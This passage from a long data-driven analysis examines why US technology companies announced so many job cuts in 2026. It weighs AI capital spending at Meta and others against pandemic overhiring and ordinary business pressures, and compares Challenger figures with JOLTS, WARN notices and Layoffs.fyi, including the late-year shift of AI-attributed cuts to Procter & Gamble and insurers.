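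Despite the denial, AI may still have influenced job cuts at Meta or elsewhere. Managers may cut jobs because they expect AI to do more of the work later. AI can also lead to dismissals without taking over the work. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools.

### Money moving to AI

Companies may also cut staff to help pay for AI, whether or not AI can do those jobs, as Andy Challenger suggested in April. If so, the companies whose capital spending is growing fastest should cut the most, even if their sales are rising, and the cuts should reach well beyond programmers.

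The sums are enormous. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared what four companies expected to spend in 2026 at different points in the year:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
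| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

In the third quarter the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined *free cash flow*, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over those twelve months. SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, expected to spend up to another $88 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

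Meta linked its layoffs to this spending more openly than the others did. At the staff meeting, Zuckerberg said Meta had "two major cost centers", computing infrastructure and people, and that investing more in one left less for the other. This meant the company had to shrink somewhat, according to Fox 29's *Meta CEO warns more layoffs possible, blames capital spending for AI*. Susan Li, the finance chief, had told investors that a leaner company would help "offset the substantial investments we are making".

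Meta's revenue was 33% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, according to Meta (2026), so falling sales can't have been the reason for its cuts. In the same week as the staff meeting, Meta raised its capital expenditure forecast by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs*. It cited higher component prices as one reason for the increase.

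#### What 8,000 jobs save

Meta's savings from the layoffs can cover only a small part of its data-centre bill. Meta reported $13.69 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026, equivalent to about $350,000 per employee a year. If salary, bonus and benefits add $150,000, each employee costs Meta about $500,000 a year. The table compares the yearly saving from cutting 8,000 jobs with capital expenditure of $140 billion, the middle of Meta's October forecast.

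| Assumed yearly cost per employee | Saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | $2.8 billion | 2.0% |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 2.9% |
| $1,000,000 | $8.0 billion | 5.7% |

If each dismissed employee cost Meta $500,000 a year, the layoffs would save enough annually to cover about ten days of capital expenditure. That estimate is probably too high, because a few very well-paid AI researchers raise the average. Much of the pay is also in shares, so the layoffs would free less cash than the estimate suggests.

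The saving in the first year is even smaller, because most of the 8,000 were still on Meta's payroll at the end of June. The company could save at most about $2 billion in 2026, and severance cost $1.18 billion.

Meta didn't need the layoffs to build its data centres, because it found far more money elsewhere. It spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Halting the buybacks freed nearly six times as much in six months as the layoffs would save in a year. Meta also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter.

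The layoffs matter more for Meta's profits. A data centre reduces profits gradually, through depreciation, while salaries reduce them straight away. Meta's depreciation and amortisation rose by $4.1 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Employing 8,000 fewer people would save about $2 billion over six months, offsetting about half of that increase. Meta's operating margin fell from 43% to 31% in the second quarter, partly because of legal and severance costs, so managers had good reason to look for savings.

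However, depreciation will soon exceed these savings. Alphabet said in October that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure was for servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If Meta splits its spending the same way, the equipment it buys in 2026 will add about $15 billion a year to its costs. Even if Meta cut another 8,000 jobs, the savings would cover only about half of that.

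#### Where the money went

Meta spent more on pay as well as on data centres. Its share-based pay rose by $4.7 billion between the two half-years, more than the layoffs would save in a full year, although it had slightly fewer employees. Meta had warned in October 2025 that pay, particularly for AI talent, would be the second-largest source of cost growth in 2026, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). Some of the savings from laying off thousands of people may therefore have gone to a much smaller number of highly paid specialists. In the March report, Andy Challenger said companies were shifting budgets "toward AI investments at the expense of jobs", a description that covers both kinds of spending.

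The evidence for other companies is less direct. Amazon and Microsoft both raised their capital expenditure and cut staff. Microsoft announced new AI investments in Japan and Australia in the same month as its buyout offer, according to Fortune (2026), but it didn't say the buyouts would help pay for AI.

Other companies don't fit the pattern. Alphabet expected to spend more than either Microsoft or Meta, yet it isn't among the companies known to have made the largest cuts from January to April. Dell and Snap cut jobs, but neither was building data centres on anything like this scale. Dell sells servers to companies that are, so the boom should have helped its business.

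### Correcting the hiring of the pandemic years

Technology companies hired quickly in 2020 and 2021, when people spent more time online and borrowing was cheap. When growth slowed, many had more staff than they needed. If the 2026 cuts were still correcting this, they should have been largest at the companies that grew the most during the pandemic.

This explanation fits the first wave of cuts well. Meta eliminated more than 20,000 positions in 2022 and 2023 after overhiring during the pandemic, according to Quartz (2026). Technology's announced cuts for January to April also peaked in 2023. But by 2026, three of the most important companies had very different histories. The table uses headcounts from their annual and quarterly reports.

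| Company | 2019 | 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 44,942 | 86,482 | About 67,500 (June 2026, without the staff being dismissed) |
| Microsoft | 144,000 | 221,000 | 228,000 (June 2025) |
| Oracle | 136,000 | 143,000 | 141,000 (May 2026) |

Meta's workforce nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022, then fell to 67,317 by the end of 2023. The company hired again, reaching 78,865 at the end of 2025. The 2026 layoffs returned headcount to about its end-of-2023 level, reversing growth that came after the pandemic boom.

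Microsoft's workforce grew by 53% between 2019 and 2022 and never returned to its earlier size, so the company could still have had too many staff. But its buyout offer was poorly suited to removing pandemic hires. Age and years of service had to total at least 70, so someone hired in 2021, with five years' service, had to be at least 65 to qualify.

Oracle's workforce hardly grew during the pandemic. It increased later, mainly because Oracle bought Cerner, a health-records company, in June 2022. Companies often cut duplicate jobs after such a purchase, and Oracle named acquisitions among the reasons for its cuts.

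Pandemic hiring may still matter indirectly. A company with too many staff can offer buyouts to older employees and keep the people it hired in 2021. Other companies may have delayed layoffs. Block, for instance, grew very fast during the pandemic but didn't announce its big layoffs until February 2026. Pandemic hiring is therefore a plausible explanation for some companies' cuts, but it doesn't explain why the sector's cuts have increased since 2024.

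### Ordinary business pressures

Companies cut jobs every year because costs rise, products fail or managers want a simpler organisation. In 2026 they also faced tariffs, the Iran war and borrowing costs. If these general pressures were the main cause, industries that make or transport goods should have cut jobs at least as heavily as software companies.

Challenger named tariffs and the Iran war as factors in the year's layoffs, according to CBS News, but few cuts had either as their stated reason. Of the 217,362 cuts in the first quarter, the firm listed 294 under tariffs and 148 under government regulations, and it had no separate category for the war. "Market/Economic Conditions" accounted for only about 8,000 of April's cuts. These figures cover every industry, so the technology figures must have been smaller.

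They probably understate the effect, since an employer hurt by tariffs may say only that it is cutting costs. Still, Challenger's detailed discussion of the war and tariffs was mostly about other industries. The firm expected the war to squeeze airlines and shipping, and Andy Challenger said tariffs and the war were likely to cost jobs in manufacturing.

Interest rates are becoming more important to big technology companies because they are borrowing more. Meta's long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such borrowing could raise the cost of capital for other businesses. Smaller technology companies might then have to cut jobs partly because larger ones are borrowing to build data centres. But Tomic was warning about future effects, six months after the April cuts.

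Weak products are a better explanation for particular layoffs. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $0.8 billion. The loss is more than twice the estimated yearly saving from the company's 8,000 layoffs. In its March report, Challenger said Meta was laying off staff in the division as it turned towards AI. In October, Meta said it would move more money from Reality Labs to AI, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

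Meta might have cut Reality Labs even without an AI boom, since few companies would accept such losses indefinitely. The boom gave Meta a more attractive use for the money. The Xbox layoffs and Intuit's cuts to management jobs in May also look like ordinary decisions about products and organisation.

Regulation and lawsuits have cost Meta much more than it will save on staff. It recorded a $10 billion charge in the third quarter for a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety. In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, and Meta plans to appeal the ruling. But the charge and the ruling both came after Meta announced its layoffs, so these costs could have influenced the layoffs only if managers expected large legal costs.

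### Which explanations fit together?

Technology's job cuts rose in early 2026, while the total for other employers outside government fell. Retail alone accounts for that fall, so the contrast doesn't show that technology had a problem the rest of the economy had escaped. It is more useful to ask why a few technology companies announced such large cuts.

The shift of money to AI fits this concentration best. Only a handful of companies are building data centres on this scale, and their spending rose sharply in 2026. Small software companies use many of the same coding tools, so if those tools were the main cause, cuts should have been spreading through the sector. There was little sign of that in March or April. But small companies may respond to the tools by hiring less, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers, or make cuts too quietly for Challenger to notice.

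Pandemic hiring explains why technology companies had more room to cut than many other employers, but not why they announced more cuts in 2026 than in 2024 or 2025. The timing of the tariffs and the war roughly matches that increase, but both affected other industries more directly.

A single round of layoffs could have several of these causes. At Meta, the cost of AI put pressure on managers to save money, and they may have believed that AI tools would let smaller teams cope. Reality Labs was an obvious place to cut because it had lost money for years.

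For any one job, though, one explanation can make another unnecessary. A company could cut the job of an employee who had too little to do without AI taking over any work. If AI really did the employee's work, cutting the job made sense even for a company that wasn't building data centres.

The evidence that companies cut jobs to shift money to AI is strongest for Meta, but Challenger probably counted most of Meta's layoffs in May. Microsoft and the unidentified employer in Texas account for much more of April's technology figure. Microsoft didn't blame AI for its buyouts. If the Texas employer was Oracle, AI was only one of several reasons it gave. The shift of money to AI is still the most likely main cause of April's cuts, but for the companies that made up most of the figure, this is largely an inference from their spending.

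## Do other data show the same pattern?

Government data confirm part of the pattern in the Challenger report. In April 2026, layoffs were up from a year earlier in the information sector, which includes many large technology companies, and down in the rest of the economy. But the sector accounted for about 3.5% of all US layoffs that month, compared with technology's 40% of announced cuts. National figures for unemployment and benefit claims show no sign of a wave of technology layoffs.

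### Twenty layoffs for every announced cut

US employers laid off or discharged 1,692,000 people in April 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), the monthly JOLTS release. That is about 20 times the 83,387 cuts Challenger counted. The Bureau later lowered its estimate by 25,000, which barely changes the ratio.

The JOLTS figure is so much larger because it covers every kind of involuntary departure from every kind of employer. The Bureau surveys a random sample of about 21,000 workplaces and uses the answers to estimate totals for the whole economy. Its layoffs include people fired for poor performance, seasonal workers whose jobs have ended and people suspended without pay for more than seven days. Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees accounted for half of April's private-sector layoffs, and those with 5,000 or more for less than 2%.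 A restaurant that lets two cooks go has no reason to announce the cuts, but JOLTS counts them if the restaurant is in the sample.

Some announced cuts, however, don't count as layoffs in JOLTS. The survey leaves out jobs abroad and vacancies that an employer stops trying to fill, and it counts retirements as "other separations". If all 8,750 people eligible for Microsoft's retirement offer had accepted it, JOLTS might have counted none of them as layoffs.

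The DOGE cuts are an extreme example of the difference. Challenger counted 216,670 DOGE cuts in March 2025, but JOLTS shows only 8,000 federal layoffs that month and 6,000 in April (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Some of the announced cuts were at contractors, which JOLTS counts in the private sector. Many of the federal employees who left must have resigned, retired or gone later, and some of the cuts never happened.

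As a result, the two sources gave opposite accounts of March 2026:

| Change from a year earlier | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, all announced cuts | −78% | −21% |
| Challenger, without government | +2% | −28% |
| JOLTS, all layoffs and discharges | +18% | −7% |

Announced cuts have fallen 50% since 2025, but JOLTS layoffs in March and April together were about 5% higher than a year earlier. The fall in announced cuts was therefore a poor guide to layoffs. When government is excluded, the two measures move in the same direction, but by very different amounts.

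The most recent figures are lower. Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, puts October's layoffs at 1,567,000.

### Layoffs in the information sector

JOLTS has no technology sector. The closest sector is information, which combines software and internet companies with media and phone companies. Most IT services firms are in professional and business services, and computer makers such as Dell are in manufacturing.

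Employers in the information sector laid off 60,000 people, or 2.1% of the sector's employees, in April 2026, up from 39,000 people a year earlier. The 2.1% rate was about twice the rate for the whole economy. The later figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Information layoffs | Change from a year earlier | Change in all other industries | Information's share of all layoffs |
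|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60,000 | +67% | +17% | 3.2% |
| April | 60,000 | +54% | −8% | 3.5% |
| September | 46,000 | +21% | −10% | 2.8% |

April's layoffs fit the Challenger pattern well, rising in information and falling elsewhere, but they were less concentrated than the announced cuts. The information sector has about 1.8% of US jobs, and its share of layoffs was about twice that. Technology's share of announced cuts was ten times its share of employment using CompTIA's estimate of technology jobs, and 23 times using the information sector's employment.

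The sector is narrow, but that explains only part of this gap. Even if every April layoff in professional and business services and in durable goods manufacturing also counted as technology, the share would be only 33%, and those sectors include temp agencies, law firms and car factories. So technology companies can't have made anything like 40% of US layoffs in April.

#### Is the rise real?

Information layoffs rose by 25,000 from April 2025 to April 2026, without seasonal adjustment, just above the 23,000 threshold for *statistical significance*, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). This means that chance in the choice of sample is unlikely to explain the increase.

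That is weak evidence on its own, because the Bureau tested 28 overlapping totals and industry groups at a confidence level that lets about one in ten pass by chance. Three passed, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Information layoffs stayed high for months, which is stronger evidence because such a run is unlikely to be sampling error. They were 50,000 in January, 53,000 in February and 60,000 in both March and April, compared with 36,000 to 42,000 in the 2025 months with comparable figures at hand. The unadjusted rate was 2.5% in January and 2.0% in February, compared with a long-term average of 1.18%, according to YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate* (2026).

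Technology companies may not have caused all of it. JOLTS counts the end of a short-term job as a layoff, so a film studio that releases its crew after a shoot adds to the same total as a software company that dismisses programmers. The published table has a single row for the whole sector, so it doesn't show the two separately.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported in early May that the information sector's layoff rate had risen from 1.3% to 2.4% in the year to March, more than in any other sector. It called this "nearly five times the US average", which was roughly true of the increase, but the rate itself was only twice the average. The Bureau later lowered the sector's March rate to 2.2%.

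By September, layoffs in the information sector were only 8,000 higher than a year earlier, well short of the 23,000 needed for statistical significance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Layoffs across the economy had fallen by 223,000, just enough to be significant.

### Yardeni's 150,000

CBS News, in its article on the April Challenger report, cited Ed Yardeni, the president of Yardeni Research, who saw some evidence of AI-related job losses in professional and business services, where layoffs had risen by 150,000 in the year to March.

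His number was right. The Bureau first estimated 527,000 layoffs for March 2026, compared with 377,000 in March 2025. It later raised the March 2026 estimate to 561,000, which makes the increase 184,000.

But the increase disappeared a month later. In April 2026 the sector had 449,000 layoffs, 31,000 fewer than in April 2025. In September it had 419,000, also fewer than a year before.

| Professional and business services | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
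|---|---|---|---|
| March | 377,000 | 561,000 | +184,000 |
| April | 480,000 | 449,000 | −31,000 |
| Average of the two months | 428,500 | 505,000 | +76,500 |
| September | 448,000 | 419,000 | −29,000 |

The increase Yardeni reported was partly due to unusually low layoffs in the sector in March 2025. March 2026 was also unusually high. The first estimate showed that layoffs in the sector rose by 99,000 from February, but according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a monthly change there has to reach about 115,000 to be significant. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, suggested that the month's rise in layoffs across the economy could be random volatility.

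Even a lasting increase would have been poor evidence about AI. The sector includes accountants, lawyers and programmers at IT services firms, but also cleaners, security guards and temporary workers. It led the economy in both hiring and layoffs in March, according to HR Brew's *Professional and business services sector led on hirings, firings in March*. One labour economist told HR Brew that AI might be creating "more turnover as jobs change" without changing the overall number of jobs. That is possible, but temp agencies could produce the same pattern without AI.

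### Payrolls, unemployment and benefit claims

The information sector lost jobs in the spring, but far fewer than one might expect from its layoffs. Hires minus all departures gives the net change in employment, and the Bureau adjusts JOLTS to keep this figure close to the one from its larger payroll survey. By this measure, the sector lost about 5,000 jobs in March, 5,000 in April and 10,000 in May, or about 0.7% of its 2.8 million jobs in total.

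The loss was small because employers in the sector still hired 78,000 people in April, only 5,000 fewer than a year earlier. A large technology company can therefore lay off thousands of people while the sector shrinks slowly. Professional and business services, which includes most IT services firms, gained about 12,000 jobs in April and 37,000 in May.

Employment in both sectors changed little in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Total payrolls fell by 6,000, after rising by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

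The first payroll estimates can be misleading. Wiseman (2026), in *The economy has been weaker than we thought*, reported a loss of 23,000 jobs in July. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised that figure to a gain of 21,000.

#### Unemployment

The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. This group includes most programmers, but also teachers, nurses and managers, so its rate is only a rough guide to unemployment among technology workers.

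Slightly fewer people had jobs than a year earlier, and unemployment fell because fewer people were working or looking for work. A laid-off programmer who stops looking for a job, for example, is no longer counted as unemployed. The lower rates are therefore a weaker sign of health than they seem.

April's technology cuts are also too few to noticeably affect the national unemployment rate. Even if all 33,361 had been in the United States and everyone affected had stayed unemployed, they would have added about 0.02 percentage points.

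#### Benefit claims

New claims for unemployment benefits were very low in 2026. According to Wiseman, they fell in one week of July to their lowest level in more than 50 years. Many of the people affected by April's announcements would have been losing their jobs around then.

This contradicts the idea that layoffs were widespread across the economy, but the weekly claims report has no industry breakdown (CME Group, 2026), so it can't show whether they were concentrated in technology. Claims may also miss some technology workers at first, because people with large severance payments have less need to apply right away and may not immediately qualify.

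### Layoff notices

WARN notices name the employer, so they can be matched to Challenger's technology companies. In March 2026, Oracle's notices covered 1,505 workers, the second-highest number for any employer, according to WARN Firehose. SK Battery America, which makes electric-car batteries, was next with 958, followed by the car-parts maker First Brands with 904. In April, notices from the drinks wholesaler Republic National Distributing covered the most workers. Technology companies appear near the top of these rankings but don't dominate them.

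WARN Firehose is a private compilation, and its data need to be read with care. Its highest figure for March, 5,316 workers at Einstein Charter Schools, is almost certainly an error. Einstein is a small group of schools in New Orleans, and the figure is larger than WARN Firehose's total for all of California.

The state totals differ from Challenger's in both directions:

| State, March 2026 | Challenger's announced cuts | Workers covered by WARN notices |
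|---|---|---|
| Texas | 15,793 | 1,848 |
| California | 6,929 | 4,430 |
| Washington | 1,281 | 2,103 |

Texas has the largest gap because Challenger counted Dell's worldwide reduction there. Washington had more workers on WARN notices than announced cuts. Its notices included Oracle's 491 layoffs, which Challenger probably left out of its March count. They may also have included layoffs from plans that Challenger had counted earlier, such as Amazon's.

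### Did the announcements predict later layoffs?

If announced cuts were a good early warning, layoffs in the information sector should have risen a few months after technology's announcements did. WARN notices normally come 60 days before a layoff, so a two-month delay is a reasonable guess. In May, Indeed Hiring Lab expected a similar delay, writing that recent announcements were "still working their way through the data" and that March might foreshadow April and May.

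Information layoffs didn't rise as expected after technology companies announced 33,361 cuts in April and about 38,000 in May. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, these layoffs fell by 4,000 in May, then were 54,000 in June and 38,000 in July, when the spring announcements should have had the most effect. They rose to 42,000 in August and 46,000 in September, which could include the people Meta dismissed in May but kept on its payroll over the summer.

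This is a weak test, because JOLTS is too imprecise to detect a plan of this size. Without Microsoft's buyouts, April's technology figure is 24,611 cuts. Even if all of them had become US information-sector layoffs that same month, the total would barely have exceeded the 23,000 needed for a statistically significant change over a year. The real effect was probably much smaller, since some of the jobs were abroad and the departures were spread over several months.

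Revisions are another problem. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of August's layoffs by 127,000, more than all the cuts Challenger counted in April.

A single large company's announcement can still be a good guide to what will happen, as Meta's was. A monthly total is a much poorer guide to layoffs across a sector, because it combines plans like Meta's with buyout offers and reductions already made.

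### Layoffs.fyi and other trackers

Layoffs.fyi, which Roger Lee has run since 2020, is the best-known private count of technology layoffs. Its total is close to Challenger's, but the two counts use different methods.

*Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) reports more than 92,000 technology layoffs at about 98 companies in 2026, as of 23 April. The article doesn't name a source for that figure, but the source is probably Layoffs.fyi, which the article credits for earlier years' totals. Challenger counted 85,411 technology cuts by the end of April.

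The sources differ most in how they treat Meta, Oracle and Microsoft. The table adjusts the tracker's total to match Challenger's probable choices. This adjustment assumes that the tracker had already added Meta and that Oracle made the large Texas cut.

| Step | Technology layoffs or cuts |
|---|---|
| Tracker's total on 23 April | 92,000 |
| Remove Meta's 8,000, which Challenger probably counted in May | 84,000 |
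| Replace 30,000 for Oracle with the 14,400 to 17,700 in Challenger's Texas figure | 68,400 to 71,700 |
| Add Microsoft's 8,750 buyouts | 77,150 to 80,450 |
| Challenger's total, January to April | 85,411 |

The remaining gap of 5,000 to 8,000 could come from cuts at smaller employers that only Challenger counted, or from cuts in the last week of April. If the tracker hadn't yet added Meta's cuts, almost no gap remains. Either way, the totals are similar partly by coincidence, so their similarity is only weak evidence that either one is correct.

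Differences in coverage explain much of the remaining difference. Layoffs.fyi tracks layoffs worldwide, while Challenger covers US-based employers but can include their jobs abroad. Layoffs.fyi also uses its own judgement about which companies are in technology.

Both sources can also present a fall in headcount as a layoff. Helhoski and VanderKnyff's list of job cuts includes Dell, which said on 16 March that it had reduced its global staff by nearly 11,000. Dell's workforce shrank from 108,000 to 97,000 over the year to 30 January, and the company attributed this partly to limits on outside hiring, according to CFO Dive. Some of the 11,000 were therefore people who left and weren't replaced. Dell's figure falls within the range of 9,400 to 13,800 that Challenger's tables imply for the company.

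The tracker's figure for Oracle is the least certain. It is 30,000, but Oracle's workforce shrank by 21,000 in the year to May, and new hires may not explain the whole difference.

#### A few large plans

The trackers do support one important Challenger finding, that a few very large plans account for most of the cuts. By Helhoski and VanderKnyff's figures, Amazon, Block, Atlassian, Dell, Oracle and Meta account for about 70,600 layoffs, or 77% of the total if that total includes all six companies.

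| Period | Layoffs | Companies | Companies per month | Layoffs per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 46 | 278 |
| 2025 | 122,549 | 257 | 21 | 477 |
| 1 January to 23 April 2026 | 92,000 | 98 | 26 | 939 |

By late April, the tracker had already counted three-quarters as many job cuts as in all of 2025. But the number of companies per month was only slightly higher than in 2025 and much lower than in 2024. The size of the average layoff changed most, doubling in a year. Small layoffs may reach the tracker late or not at all, so the last row probably has too few companies. Still, these data show no sign of job cuts spreading to many more technology companies.

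JOLTS shows a faint version of the same pattern. Layoffs at workplaces with 5,000 or more employees, across all private industries, rose from 18,000 in February to 39,000 in March, then fell to 28,000 in April, compared with 18,000 in April 2025. But the Bureau said the layoff rate for this group changed little or not at all in April. These figures are also grouped by the size of the workplace rather than the company, so a cut spread over many Amazon offices might not show up in this group.

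### Finding another job

Technology workers who lost their jobs in spring 2026 were looking in a poor market, even though the national one was fairly good. Information employers had 134,000 open jobs at the end of April 2025 and 87,000 a year later, on the first estimate. Comparing openings with the month's layoffs gives a rough idea of the competition:

| Job openings per layoff | April 2025 | April 2026 |
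|---|---|---|
| Information | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Whole economy | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Information workers were also less willing to leave their jobs. About 26,000 quit in April, down from 31,000 a year before. Indeed Hiring Lab reported the same pattern in Indeed's job adverts, with about 30% fewer for IT infrastructure, operations and support than before the pandemic.

Many technology workers can look for work outside the sector, since banks, hospitals and government agencies also employ programmers. But Chen, Kudlyak and Mikhlin, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that unemployed graduates aged 25 to 54, who normally return to work fastest, were struggling to find new jobs. Wiseman reports that the researchers weren't sure why, but suspected slower hiring by technology companies and government contractors, among other causes.

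Few people were becoming unemployed, but some of those who did stayed unemployed, which helps explain how unemployment among graduates could be low while those who lost a job had a hard time. In November 2026, the number of people out of work for less than five weeks was 623,000 lower than a year earlier, while 28% of all unemployed people had been looking for at least 27 weeks. These figures cover every occupation, so a programmer dismissed in April may have done better or worse than the average.

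The job market had improved somewhat by the autumn. Job openings in October were the highest since May 2024, according to Carter. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that finance and professional services led them, under a headline about "AI-vulnerable fields". But the hiring rate held steady that month, so the new openings had not yet led to more people finding work.

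## Did the concentration last?

Technology's share of announced job cuts stayed close to 40% in May, then fell to 30% in July and 9% in November 2026. Technology still has by far the most cuts for the year because it announced so many by the end of May.

| Month in 2026 | Technology cuts | All cuts | Technology share | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 33,361 | 83,387 | 40% | 26% |
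| May | 38,242 | 97,006 | 39% | 11% |
| June | 15,503 | 45,849 | 34% | 3% |
| July | 9,867 | 33,429 | 30% | 21% |
| August | 6,103 | 52,881 | 12% | 15% |
| September and October | 16,375 | 87,275 | 19% | 19% |
| November | 6,949 | 75,321 | 9% | 17% |

September and October share a row because their combined technology figure is calculated by subtraction. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 178,450 technology cuts through November. Subtracting November's cuts and the 155,126 announced by the end of August leaves 16,375. The all-industry figure is also calculated by subtraction, using the total of 617,189 through October from *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026).

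Technology companies announced more cuts in May than in April. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists May as the sector's highest month for cuts since August 2024. In the same release, Andy Challenger called it the steepest since early 2023, but August 2024 was higher, with 39,563 cuts.

If electronics, telecommunications and FinTech companies count as technology too, the share peaked in May rather than April. Those three industries announced 6,207 cuts in May, nearly all of them in FinTech, which brings the share to 46%. The share fell to 36% in June and July and 21% in August. FinTech companies announced another 7,687 cuts from September to November, and including them raises the share for those months from 14% to 19%. Challenger's narrow definition therefore makes the fall look somewhat steeper than it was.

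### Why the share fell

Technology's share fell mostly because its own monthly cuts dropped by 82% between May and November. The share came down slowly at first because cuts in all other industries were also falling, from 58,764 in May to 23,562 in July. In August, the other industries doubled their cuts while technology's fell again, and technology's share dropped by 18 points to 12%. If the other industries had stayed at July's level, the share would have been 21%.

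Job cuts outside technology rose from 50,026 in April to 68,372 in November. Even if they had stayed at April's level, technology's share in November would have been only 12%.

The summer lull in layoffs that CME Group pointed out explains little of the drop in technology's share. A lull that affects every industry equally leaves the shares unchanged, and technology's share didn't recover in the autumn. Technology also doesn't have a regular weak season, since its share was above half in August 2024 and November 2022.

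A better explanation is that technology companies stopped announcing very large job cuts. The sector had 14% of all cuts from August to November, which is within the 12% to 17% range it would have had in April without Microsoft and the unidentified employer in Texas. Cuts in Texas also fell from 19,712 in April to 1,326 in August.

One large employer may still have accounted for a large share of technology's July cuts. Subtracting the other months from Washington's year-to-date total gives 5,315 cuts there in July, compared with 1,247 in June and 1,183 in August. If one technology company announced the extra 4,000 or so, those cuts were about two-fifths of the sector's total that month.

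From June to November 2026, technology companies announced 54,797 of 294,755 job cuts, or just under 19%. Their share in the same months of 2025 was 17%. By this measure, technology's share had almost returned to its level of a year earlier, and its number of cuts was 30% lower.

### Why technology still leads the year

Technology announced 178,450 cuts through November, 26% of the year's total. That is far more than Consumer Products, with 51,131, or Transportation, with 45,685. Technology's cuts from January to April alone exceed either of those totals.

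Half of technology's cuts for the eleven months came in March, April and May. A year-to-date share includes those months until December, so it changes more slowly than the monthly figures. The year-to-date share peaked at 31.4% in June, two months after the monthly share, and was still 29% in August, when technology fell to third for the month behind Consumer Products and Food. In its August release, Challenger, Gray & Christmas could accurately report both that August was technology's lowest month of the year and that the sector led all industries for 2026.

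Technology kept announcing many job cuts after the peak. It announced 54,797 from June to November, more than Consumer Products (36,649) or Food (32,792). Those two industries announced more than Technology in some months because they had a few very large announcements.

The comparison with 2025 changed much faster than the share did:

| Period | Technology cuts, 2025 | Technology cuts, 2026 | Change |
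|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 64,118 | 85,411 | +33% |
| January to June | 76,214 | 139,156 | +83% |
| January to August | 102,239 | 155,126 | +52% |
| January to November | 153,536 | 178,450 | +16% |

The 83% increase was partly a base effect, because technology companies had announced only 1,498 cuts in June 2025. The year-to-date increase fell from 52% to 16% for two reasons. First, technology companies had announced 51,297 cuts from September to November 2025, including 33,281 in October, 14,000 of them at Amazon. Matching that total in the same months of 2026 would have lowered the increase to 34%, because three months without growth dilute the earlier rise. Second, they announced only 23,324 cuts in those months of 2026, which accounts for the rest of the fall.

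### AI-attributed cuts leave the technology sector

From May to July, AI-attributed cuts stayed close in number to technology cuts. Both fell over the summer, but in November AI-attributed cuts jumped to 20,992 while technology cuts stayed low. The monthly figures from August onwards come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), with September's calculated by subtraction. The last column shows how many AI-attributed cuts must have come from outside technology, even if every technology cut that month was attributed to AI.

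| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all cuts | Minimum outside technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% | 337 |
| June | 14,029 | 31% | 0 |
| July | 10,970 | 33% | 1,103 |
| August | 3,462 | 7% | 0 |
| September | 3,961 | 9% | 0 |
| October | 1,265 | 3% | 0 |
| November | 20,992 | 28% | 14,043 |

At least two-thirds of November's AI-attributed cuts were therefore outside the technology sector. Andy Challenger said they came from "consumer product makers and insurers, not just technology companies". Consumer Products announced 16,807 cuts that month, its highest total since at least 2012. Insurers announced 5,711, their most on record and slightly more than the 5,459 they announced in November 2008.

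24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) slightly overstates the case in describing this as a trend previously confined to technology, since Challenger had already attributed cuts at chemical companies, FinTech companies and Visa to AI. But those earlier cuts were small compared with November's. By July, Challenger had recorded only one AI-attributed plan in health care, for 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth provider.

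#### One process spreading, or two large plans?

The November jump depends mainly on Procter & Gamble. Challenger most likely counted 15,600 cuts for the company's plan, which runs to 2030. If it attributed all of them to AI, Procter & Gamble accounts for 74% of the month's AI-attributed cuts. All other employers then account for 5,392, fewer than the 6,280 cuts Challenger attributed to AI in November 2025.

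Allstate, an insurer based in Illinois, probably accounts for much of the remainder. Challenger doesn't give the size of Allstate's plan, but Illinois had 7,160 cuts in November, up from 2,058 a year earlier. The Procter & Gamble plan and all the insurers' cuts together come to 21,311, slightly more than the AI total. So technology companies, which dominated the AI category in spring, may have contributed very little in November.

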